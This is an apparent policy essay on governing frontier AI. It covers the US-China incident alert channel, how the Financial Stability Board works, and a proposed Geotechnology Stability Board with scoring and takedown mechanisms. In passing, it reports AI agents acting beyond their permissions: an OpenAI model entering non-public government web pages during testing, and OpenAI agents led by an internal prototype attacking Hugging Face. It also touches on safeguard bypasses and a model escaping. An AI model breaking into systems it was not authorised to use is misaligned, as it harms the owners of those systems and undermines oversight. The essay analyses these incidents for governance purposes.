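The governments made the most progress on warnings, which the essay did not propose, and the least on inspection, its most distinctive proposal. This is probably because inspectors may find things a government wants to hide, while a warning line lets it choose what to share.

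In September, Amodei had suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing began with the alerts instead. This is quicker, but it leaves them with no shared rules for an alert to refer to.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

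Suppose AI agents that an American company is testing break into a Chinese hospital's network on a Friday night. The hospital's security staff see an attack coming from American servers. The company's engineers know it is an accident, but for Beijing to find out, they first have to tell an American official. That official then has to decide the incident is serious enough to raise with China, reach the right person there and convince them.

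Neither government has published rules for these steps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that their public statements do not specify which officials would run the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert or how the other government should respond. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

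China calls the forum an AI dialogue, while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term. Bessent described the channel as a way to report incidents involving a country's "SI" models. If Washington takes "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, the two governments might disagree about whether the channel covers a weaker model that shut down a power grid, with China thinking it does and the US thinking it doesn't.

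An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold for a warning. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. If the site had been Chinese, a rule based on unauthorized entry would have required a warning, but a rule based on harm probably would not have.

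Unauthorized entry is a better trigger for an alert than damage. A company can often establish within hours that its model has acted on someone else's computers without permission, while assessing the damage may take weeks. This rule would produce more alerts, many about minor events, but a government that receives them often also learns what an honest alert looks like. The channel would need a second trigger for dangers that don't involve a model breaking in, such as the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

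Governments also have reasons to stay silent. A government that sends a warning reveals which model failed and roughly how, and its rival might use that information to justify sanctions or to embarrass it. The two sides could promise not to publish alerts or use them in trade disputes. That promise would be easier to believe if the officials who negotiate tariffs did not run the channel.

Earlier communication lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system was readily achievable, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He argued that both sides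 need only accept that they are vulnerable for such a system to work, even if they do not trust each other. He also said that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help to establish the facts early in a crisis.

*Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an emergency. The Belgrade bombing supports this argument, because the two governments already had a phone line then and it wasn't enough. A monthly test call, with a made-up incident for each side to classify, would cost almost nothing. It would show whether anyone answers and reveal disagreements about the threshold before they mattered.

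Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The channel will remain only an intention until they name the two offices that will staff it, which would be a modest task for that meeting.

### How much to expect

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2024 that geopolitical rivalry would defeat ambitious plans such as Bremmer and Suleyman's. He based this on governments' actions rather than their joint declarations. The United States began requiring licenses to export advanced chips in October 2022. China responded in August 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and the United States widened its controls two months later.

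Huq saw the same pattern in technical standards and data. By 2019, China had signed 89 agreements on standards with 39 countries and regions. The EU later chose European rather than international bodies to write the standards for its AI Act. In October 2023, the United States dropped its demand at the WTO for free movement of data across borders. Huq also noted that the US government required AI developers at home to disclose information about their models while signing trade deals that barred other countries from demanding source code. He expected rival legal blocs to form and thought they might make even an IPCC-style panel impossible.

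Huq was too pessimistic about the panel, which exists, and about talks between Washington and Beijing, if he thought rivalry would prevent them. But he was right about chips, and the new American restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting fit his argument. Rivalry has limited cooperation to subjects where neither side has to give anything up.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should stay within those limits. They want technical experts to share methods for testing models and reducing risks, starting with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it is useful at home, not in return for a concession. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American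 models off the agenda.

This approach suits risks that each government wants to reduce regardless of what the other does. A terrorist who learned from a Chinese model how to make a virus could attack China, so Beijing gains from better tests even if Washington neglects them. But the approach cannot slow a race. If each government believes that the first to build a much stronger model will gain a decisive advantage, each will prefer to keep building however careful the other is. Only a commitment that both can check would change that, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave such commitments out.

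In July 2026 they wrote that a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines, which the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. This was slightly too cautious, since the two governments agreed on the incident channel about ten weeks later. But the forecast was right about the red lines, the more demanding half of Triolo's idea, which the governments did not agree on.

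American experts disagree about how far to go. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that constrain China's AI development and place modest constraints on America's. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose AI arms control altogether (Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). They start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. That premise explains why states race, but it does not settle whether they should agree to limits, because a state can also want to limit a rival's power more than it wants to increase its own.

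Chinese experts mostly favor a narrow agenda too. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed joint or parallel exercises and lines of communication for incidents. Sun suggested extending the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and adding more detailed rules for assessing risk. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

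Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept a passive place in rules that the United States had defined alone, and that the effort must include developing countries. In principle, this leaves room for Bremmer and Suleyman's third-party inspector, since Beijing would object less to a neutral inspector than to an American one. Washington is at least as big an obstacle as Beijing, because Trump opposes any global body with power over AI.

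Open-source models are likely to cause the most trouble for a joint effort against proliferation. Almost all of China's models are open, and Beijing relies on them to spread its technology at home and abroad. It would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold China back, so MacCarthy and Schonander advise against it. They do want the two countries to work together on the unsolved technical problem of making these models safer. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council another reason to be cautious about restricting open models. In July, his company tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked it, and it fought off the agents with an open model from China.

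Other countries could see a US–China system for monitoring chips as an agreement between the two leading powers to keep everyone else behind. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Bremmer and Suleyman described AI as a problem of the global commons and not just the preserve of two superpowers, so under a bilateral regime on their model, the US and China would need to show other governments what they count and why.

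## How the Financial Stability Board works

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gets its influence from its members, who can close banks, fine them and change laws at home, and who have promised each other to use these powers in similar ways. The FSB can't close or fine a bank itself, or make a government change its laws. Bremmer and Suleyman based their Geotechnology Stability Board on the FSB, but they wanted their board to be able to take down dangerous AI models.

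### Origins and members

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which began work in 1999 under a mandate from the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the damage from the collapse of a few large firms spread around the world, and governments spent enormous sums rescuing banks. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 decided to replace the forum with a stronger body, and in September they endorsed its charter. They could do this in under six months because the charter was not a treaty that parliaments had to ratify.

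The revised *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) limits membership to public authorities and international bodies. The members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including Russia, and from the EU. The United States sends its Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and China sends its finance ministry, central bank and banking regulator. The IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and the committees that write global financial standards also belong. Banks do not, although the chair can invite private companies to particular sessions. About 70 other jurisdictions take part only through regional groups.

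The members meet in a plenary, which decides everything by consensus. Large economies have more seats, but the extra seats matter less than they would in a vote, because a determined objector can hold up a decision. Governments have to send senior officials, such as a central bank governor, the head of a regulator or a deputy finance minister. Officials of that rank can often start carrying out a decision when they return home.

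The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Under the articles of association it adopted in January 2013, the FSB's policy decisions aren't binding either, and members can stay out of any decision that conflicts with their own laws (FSB 2013). Members still commit to adopting international financial standards and to letting other members review how well they have done so. The charter allows the FSB to publish the results but includes no penalties.

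### From a weakness to a national rule

The FSB's work follows a cycle, as its response to "too big to fail" banks shows. One of its standing committees looks for weaknesses in the financial system and proposes action to the plenary. In this case, the 2008 financial crisis had already exposed the weakness. Governments had rescued large banks because letting them collapse would have done more damage. A bank that expects a rescue can borrow cheaply and take bigger risks, since taxpayers will bear part of any loss.

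Members then agree on a standard. In 2009 the G20 asked the FSB for ways to close a failing financial group without a wider crisis, and in 2011 it endorsed a package of measures. The FSB itself wrote the standard for closing banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that writes global rules for banks, worked out how to identify the banks that needed stricter treatment. This division of labor is usual because the FSB writes standards only where no other body covers the subject or an issue affects several parts of finance.

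National authorities then have to turn the standard into law. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) accepts "the independence of jurisdictions in deciding when and how" to do this. Some variation is harmless, because countries have different financial systems. But if one country leaves out an important rule, banks can move their riskiest business there.

Finally, members review each other, either by examining one country or by comparing many countries on a single subject. The Basel Committee separately checks whether governments have adopted its rules on time and whether their national versions match the originals. The FSB reports the results to the G20 and uses them to look for rules that are not working, which can start the cycle again.

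### Scoring a bank

The list of global systemically important banks shows how such a standard works. *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, sets out the method for scoring banks. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a very safe bank can have a high score.

The score has five parts, each worth 20 percent: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. The Basel Committee uses 13 indicators to measure them. For each indicator, it divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300 points on that indicator. The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list and a few that national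 supervisors add.

The table scores an invented bank against the sample totals for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Trading volume counts as one indicator, although the committee publishes separate totals for bonds and shares.

| Part of the score | Indicator | Invented bank (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
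| Size | Total exposures | 2,000 | 112,282 | 178.1 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries | 800 | 26,525 | 301.6 |
| | Liabilities to other countries | 600 | 21,778 | 275.5 |
| Links to financial firms | Assets | 250 | 11,305 | 221.1 |
| | Liabilities | 250 | 11,117 | 224.9 |
| | Securities issued | 350 | 20,204 | 173.2 |
| Difficulty of replacement | Assets held for clients | 3,000 | 227,864 | 131.7 |
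| | Payments | 70,000 | 3,448,906 | 203.0 |
| | New shares and bonds underwritten | 200 | 9,105 | 219.7 |
| | Trading volume, bonds | 5,000 | 242,670 | 206.0 |
| | Trading volume, shares and other securities | 5,000 | 250,876 | 199.3 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives | 25,000 | 715,872 | 349.2 |
| | Assets without a reliable market price | 18 | 756 | 238.1 |
| | Securities held for trading or sale | 150 | 4,445 | 337.5 |

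The next step is to average the points within each part. The two cross-border indicators average (301.6 + 275.5) ÷ 2, or 288.6. Links to financial firms average 206.4 and complexity averages 308.3. In the replacement part, client assets and payments count for a third each, while underwriting and trading volume count for a sixth each, which gives 181.9. Size has only one indicator, so it stays at 178.1. The average of the five parts is 232.7, which rounds to 233.

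Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its score determines how much extra capital it needs. Capital is shareholders' money, which can absorb losses while the bank still pays everyone it owes. The extra amount is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) gives the number of banks in each group on the list of 25 November 2026.

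| Score | Extra capital | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JP Morgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

With 233 points, the invented bank needs extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €800 billion, that comes to €12 billion. The bank keeps this money but has to raise it from shareholders instead of borrowing it. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than lenders do (an invented figure), the surcharge costs about €720 million a year.

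The label's other obligations include stricter supervision, preparations for an orderly closure and rules on "total loss-absorbing capacity", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial Stability Board releases 2025 G-SIB list* (2025). Under those rules, a bank must have enough capital and special debt to cover its losses if it fails. The authorities can cancel the debt or turn it into shares, so that investors pay for the failure before taxpayers do.

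### Where the score can mislead

Supervisors can propose moving a bank up or down from where the formula places it, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. The Basel Committee then makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision. A bank can check its own score because the indicators and sample totals are public.

A bank can also use these figures to plan around the rules. The invented bank is only four points above the next group down. It could cut its derivatives by €4 trillion, or 16 percent, just before the end of the year and rebuild the position in January. The cut would lower its score to 229 and reduce its surcharge by €4 billion.

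Real banks do something similar. The Basel Committee found that banks made sizeable adjustments around year-end, especially in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. On 16 October 2026 the Committee published final measures against the practice and began consulting on the whole scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026). The list was 15 years old by then, so even an obvious loophole took a long time to close.

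The Basel Committee also scores banks on how hard they are to replace. In 2013 it found that this part of the score affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities more than intended, so it capped the part at 500 points. In a worked example from an older version of the committee's chapter, the cap reduces a bank's replacement score from 837 to 500 and its total from 350 to 283, which puts it in a lower group. The cap keeps one part from dominating the total, but it also understates the importance of a firm that others cannot do without.

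The process is also slow. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used data from the end of 2024, and banks that moved up had until 1 January 2027 to meet the higher surcharge. Two years is a reasonable time for a bank to raise billions from shareholders, and few banks change drastically in that time.

A list of firms doesn't suit every industry. The FSB published one for insurers in 2013, formally suspended it from 2020 and ended it in 2022. Insurance supervisors now assess risk across the whole sector, including activities that many smaller firms share.

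### The powers behind the FSB

Putting a bank on the list has little effect unless someone can enforce the consequences. The FSB relies on national authorities to enforce them, and those authorities had most of the necessary powers before the FSB existed.

| Task | Who can do it | What the FSB contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a bank's data and inspect its books | National supervisors | A common reason to collect the same data |
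| Set binding capital rules | Legislatures and regulators | Support for the Basel Committee's standards and reports on adoption |
| Lend to a bank that is running out of cash | Central banks | Plans and contacts made in advance |
| Close a failing bank and distribute its losses | National authorities with special legal powers | The international standard for those powers |

A federal rule makes the formula binding in the United States. Under the rule, whose text appears on CustomsMobile, a US bank group that scores 130 points or more is systemically important and must calculate its surcharge every year. The Federal Reserve can enforce the rule because it supervises the group. It can also set higher requirements than the Basel Committee, whose standards are minimums. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six US banks face higher surcharges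 under American rules than under Basel rules.

Capital alone can't save a bank whose customers all want their money back on the same day. Its loans may be good, but it can't turn them into cash that quickly. A central bank can lend against them within hours. If the bank can't be saved, the authorities need a legal procedure that lets them take control of it over a weekend, impose losses on shareholders and bondholders, and keep payments going on Monday. The FSB's standard describes what such a procedure should include, but each country has to pass its own law.

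Three older institutions provide much of the FSB's expertise and support. The IMF works with it on early-warning exercises. The IMF and the World Bank also examine countries' financial systems in detail, and FSB reviewers use their public reports as evidence. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives the FSB funding and offices in Basel. It also hosts the Basel Committee, so the people who write the bank rules work in the same place as those who track their adoption.

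### How well members have kept their promises

Governments have adopted much of what they agreed after the crisis. The derivatives market reforms are largely complete, and most of the first Basel III bank standards, published in 2010, are in force across the membership, although many countries missed the deadlines by a long way.

The Basel rules of 2017 have done worse. Countries were supposed to apply them from January 2023, but in October 2025 the United States and Britain had still not put the last of them into force, and Britain was planning to start in 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that failed to win acceptance. They tried again in 2026, but Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new proposal had no deadline. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes'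 *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

These figures come partly from the FSB's own review, which South Africa requested when it chaired the G20 in 2025. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, leads the review with a small group of current plenary members. Because they are insiders, their criticism is more convincing than their praise. They found "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years" and calculated that Basel III would take nearly 20 years from conception to full use, which they called a sign that the system lacked agility.

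Countries had generally made the most progress on reforms agreed soon after the crisis and less on later ones. Quarles's group suggested that the memory of the crisis had pushed governments to act, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had later shifted their attention. In its interim report, the group left the causes for a second phase of work. In its annual report for 2025, the FSB (2026) acknowledged the slowdown and said it would look for the root causes and improve its monitoring. Better monitoring can reveal delays sooner, but it won't help much if a government has changed its mind about a reform.

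A treaty might not have done better. The US Senate could have refused to ratify it, and a treaty with penalties would have attracted fewer members. The FSB's approach got all the main financial powers, including governments that agree on little else, to accept the same standards. But the largest members, whose banks would do the most damage if they failed, can fall years behind in adopting them without any formal consequence.

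### Credit Suisse

The system faced a test in March 2023, when customers of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse were withdrawing their money, having lost confidence in it after years of scandals and losses. The bank was on the FSB's list and met its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities had a plan for closing it under the special procedure that the FSB had promoted since 2011, but they instead arranged for its larger rival UBS to take it over, supported by emergency loans from the central bank and government guarantees.

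The list had rightly included Credit Suisse, since governments everywhere worried about what its collapse would do. But it gave no warning, because the score doesn't measure how likely a bank is to fail. The list could even mislead the public, who don't see the other tools supervisors use to judge a bank's health. An earlier FSB list had lowered Credit Suisse's capital requirement, as GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported. A troubled bank that shrinks becomes less important to the world economy, so its capital surcharge can fall while its chance of failing rises.

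Unlike in 2008, the panic did not become a global crisis. Quarles's group credited the reforms already in force with helping to prevent a more severe crisis. That is plausible, since other large banks had much more capital than in 2008. But emergency loans and guarantees from several governments also helped, and nobody can say what would have happened without the reforms.

The FSB did poorly on the promise to end "too big to fail". The Swiss state took on risk to save Credit Suisse, and the rescue made UBS, another large bank, even larger. UBS has been the only Swiss bank in the Basel Committee's sample since the end of 2023.

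The case also showed that a law alone is not enough to make a closure procedure work. A bank still needs cash during a closure, and the authorities have to be sure that foreign courts will accept the losses they impose. Quarles's group found that some countries lacked funding arrangements or the legal powers they needed. By the end of 2025 most countries had the basic procedures, but the FSB described progress as "evident but uneven", according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report* (2025). JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme* lists a review of public emergency funding and work on imposing losses across borders, both of which bear directly on the choice the Swiss authorities faced in 2023.

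### Frontier AI in 2026

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, the FSB began asking its members what they knew about the danger to banks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Banks run on a lot of old software, and an attacker with a similar model might find its flaws before the banks do.

Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's committee on risks, said the FSB would share the available information "so that everybody is working with the right information". He saw no immediate crisis but thought faster discovery of flaws made good cyber defenses much more important. FSB members discussed the model during the IMF and World Bank meetings in April, when officials were already worried that countries outside the United States had little access to it.

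The FSB was well suited to this task because it could bring central banks and regulators together within weeks and save each of them from investigating alone. But it could share only what members knew and were willing to pass on. It had no right to test Mythos and could not make Anthropic give a Canadian or Japanese regulator access. National law lets members demand the data they need from banks, but most of them depended on Anthropic or the Americans for information about Mythos.

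On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, published a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He named cyberattacks as the most immediate danger from frontier AI. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports his warning that AI could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks and undermine confidence in the whole financial system. He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild their main systems from "bare metal" (empty machines) after a serious attack. He also worried that many firms rely on the same few technology suppliers.

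Bailey also saw a financial danger in the AI boom. AI companies and cloud providers had invested heavily in each other, and investors had borrowed to buy shares at high prices. A fall in one company's value could therefore spread to others and across borders. The FSB is familiar with this kind of problem, and its members can respond by collecting data on borrowing and tightening the rules for banks that lend to investors. They can also make banks practice recovering from an attack.

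Financial authorities have much less control over AI models than over banks. Bailey asked governments to take "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment", and the FSB (2026) said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". That mandate covers finance. A bank supervisor can order a bank to fix its software, but usually has no say over whether an AI company releases the model that finds the flaws. In June, when the US government wanted Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, it used its own powers over the company and did not need the FSB.

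## Designing the Geotechnology Stability Board

By December 2026 the UN had its scientific panel, and the US and China had agreed to set up a line for incident warnings, but the Geotechnology Stability Board was still only a proposal.

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman gave the board four jobs: look for weaknesses through which AI could threaten geopolitical stability, reduce the risk of a crisis spreading, stop technology companies from "hiding behind corporate domiciles" (the countries where they register), and have extremely dangerous models taken down.

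The last job goes beyond the FSB's powers. Governments set up the FSB quickly partly because it could not give them orders, so a board with a takedown power would probably be much harder to negotiate.

Eurasia Group argued for the board on the grounds that AI will almost certainly spread, making it more likely that rogue groups will turn it into a weapon. That is a reason to prepare for models already in circulation, which an international body can control least. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposed bodies, places the board among those meant for emergency response. The review raises the possible objection that once a dangerous system is in use, countermeasures could be very hard to coordinate or come far too late.

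The problem of corporate domiciles is easier to solve. Suppose a company registers in a small country with no AI law, rents a data center in a second country and sells to customers in a third. If its model causes harm, each government can argue that another should act. The board could prevent this by naming a lead regulator for each large developer and giving the other governments a right to the same information. Each government would still apply only its own law on its own territory, so this would be a good first task for the board.

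Contagion is harder to define for AI than for banks, which can spread losses to each other through loans. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists links that could spread problems from one AI company to another, including shared cloud providers, base models, training data and testing tools. A coordinator would raise an alarm if, for example, the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two or more companies within one reporting period, a pattern no company could see from its own records.

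### Where the comparison with banking holds

Mehta worked out AI counterparts for six tools of bank regulation. The table applies a similar test to the five parts of the financial system that the board would most need to copy.

| Part of the financial system | Closest thing in AI in December 2026 | Could the board rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors with power over firms | The EU's AI Office, and government testing institutes with weaker powers | Yes in the EU; elsewhere governments would have to add powers |
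| Regular, comparable data | Companies' own reports, and what the EU can demand | Governments could build it, but it would be harder to check than a bank's accounts |
| Capital buffers | Testing and security that companies mostly choose for themselves | Governments could require more precautions, but these can't absorb losses |
| Emergency lending | None | No, although defenders could get emergency help |
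| Orderly closure | Switching off a model that runs on its developer's servers | Governments could build it for such models, but not for open-weight ones |

The FSB works because its members have the authority to act in their own countries, which many of the officials who would sit on an AI board lack. In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau collect reports and the government's AI testing center do the technical work. But neither has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to punish a company that hides one. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

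Data would be a problem even if companies cooperated. What a bank owns must equal what it owes plus its shareholders' capital, so an auditor who finds a mismatch knows that something is wrong. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounting identity to audit. Investors also constantly reprice a bank's shares and debts, which can alert a supervisor to trouble, but no market prices the chance that a model will misbehave. A board could still collect useful figures on computing power, running agents, incidents and standard test results. It would need patience, since bank regulators took decades to build the reporting systems they now use.

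Bank capital makes risky business more expensive and absorbs losses. Mehta's "safety buffers" would likewise make riskier AI systems more expensive to develop and release. The developer of such a system would have to test it more, pay for more independent audits, isolate it better and release it more slowly. These requirements would tighten when AI's capabilities were rising unusually fast, much as banks may have to hold more capital during a lending boom. But the buffers wouldn't absorb the losses from an attack that the testers failed to foresee. A compensation fund could pay for some of the damage, though no fund could make up for a pandemic.

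Emergency lending has no real counterpart in AI governance. In the crisis of 2007–08, according to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, assets lost more than $2 trillion in value, and central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. A central bank can lend as much of its own currency as it needs to because it creates the money, but nobody can create safety that way after a dangerous model has spread. Mehta concludes that this makes the rules that apply beforehand more important.

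The nearest substitute is to help defenders. After safeguards on American models hampered its defense against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model "vetted and ready" on their own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The board could keep a list of trusted hospitals, banks and security teams, and developers could agree to give them less restricted models within hours of an attack. These models would help them defend against hackers but not against a biological virus.

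Orderly closure is more promising for models that stay on a company's servers. The two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 returned on 30 June with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The Stack. But the means to make a closure orderly are still missing. A hospital that depends on a withdrawn model, for example, needs a replacement the same day.

Large banks write "living wills", plans for closing without wider damage. Mehta wants developers to write similar plans for retiring or shutting down models, and notes that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause and adopted safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. The board could promote a standard plan and ask important customers to practice switching to a backup model for one day each year. Shutdown plans would not work for open-weight models, because their developers cannot turn them off.

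### Scoring a developer

Bremmer and Suleyman compared the largest technology companies to systemically important banks but did not explain how to identify such companies. Mehta proposes a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have wide effects. A simple scoring method could copy the one for banks by averaging an institution's share of the world total on five equally weighted measures. The figures below are invented.

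| Share of the world total | Large developer | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training advanced models | 30% | 0.1% |
| People using AI from a foreign company | 25% | 0% |
| AI use in hospitals, banks and power companies | 40% | 0% |
| Customers unable to switch to another supplier within a month | 20% | 0% |
| AI agents working without close supervision | 35% | 0% |
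| Average | 30% | 0.02% |

The large developer's score is (30 + 25 + 40 + 20 + 35) ÷ 5, or 30 percent. On the scale for banks that would be 3,000 points, more than five times the score of any bank on the November 2026 list. AI is so concentrated that the board would need its own cutoff. Because all the scores add up to 100 percent, a cutoff of 5 percent would limit the list to 20 developers, few enough for the board to stay in direct contact with them all.

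The small developer scores 0.02 percent, or two points. Now suppose it publishes an open-weight model that can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply. The bank method measures how much damage a firm's collapse would do, and this developer's collapse would do very little. The danger is that its model would work well for someone who wants to carry out the attack.

Waiting for the model to become popular would not solve this. The developer's score might rise later, but the harm could happen before then, and the developer's customer records don't include people who run their own copies.

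Mehta suggests a measure for each model as well as a category for large developers. The measure multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can reach. A popular chatbot might score 0.3 for independence and 0.8 for reach, so its computing power would be multiplied by 0.24. A highly independent research model in an isolated test might score 0.9 and 0.01, for a multiplier of 0.009. If both models used the same computing power in training, the research model's result would be about one twenty-seventh of the chatbot's.

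That result would be badly misleading if the research model escaped. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for the reach of very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the research model would score 0.09, more than a third of the chatbot's score. The July attack supports this correction because the model that led it was an internal prototype with no public users.

Developers would also have reason to understate their scores. Banks have the same incentive, and under the latest Basel rules a bank's own risk models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard method's result. Mehta proposes that AI developers publish their own estimates next to standard ones so that outsiders can see the difference.

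The board would need a list of important developers and a separate test for whether an individual model is dangerous, whoever made it. The Financial Stability Board's decision to abandon its list of systemically important insurers also supports this approach.

### Taking down an open-weight model

If the board had existed in September 2026, it would have faced a difficult case. An American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. In a joint report describing the case, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) said the model was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The US standards institute NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so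 far.

The model may not have been "extremely dangerous" in Bremmer and Suleyman's sense. It was by Anthropic's standard in April, but defenders had five months after that to repair their software. A competitor had reported the model's abilities, so the board would have needed its own test. If the board decided by consensus, as the FSB does, it would then also have needed China's agreement.

Someone would also need the legal power to carry out the order. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists existing US powers that could support some oversight, including the Defense Production Act, export rules and emergency economic powers, but says new legislation is almost certainly necessary for a robust system. Export rules worked against Anthropic because the company controlled who could use its models.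 It is less clear how they would apply to model files that anyone can download.

Even a lawful order would come too late for some copies. If 2,000 people downloaded a model before the order and the authorities got 99 percent of them to delete it, 20 copies would remain, and their owners could upload them again. Something similar happened after the platform Civitai banned image generators designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A platform can recognize an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single parameter produces a new fingerprint and leaves the model working as before.

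Removal would still stop casual users, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model for people without their own chips. These measures would barely hinder a state or a well-funded criminal group.

Honest users would lose more. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Much of that use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees estimated that replacing these models could take months of work.

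According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. An order to Alibaba would therefore not affect Airbnb's use of the models. The board would need to reach Airbnb and every other company with a copy, and it could not identify many of them.

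One of the committees' 12 recommendations would help with this. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want an AI "bill of materials", which would presumably list the models inside a product. With such records, the board could warn the users of a flawed model even if it could not remove the model. Such warnings might be more useful than the takedown power.

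The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative. They cite security, reporting that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. But an international order against a Chinese model would also help its American competitors, and Beijing would suspect that this was the motive even if the evidence were sound. In July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, so an American official on the board might have a reason besides security to vote for a takedown.

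A ban could also weaken defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that a Chinese open model helped Hugging Face detect the July attack and understand its scope. If the board had removed open models with hacking skills a month before the attack, Hugging Face might have lost that model.

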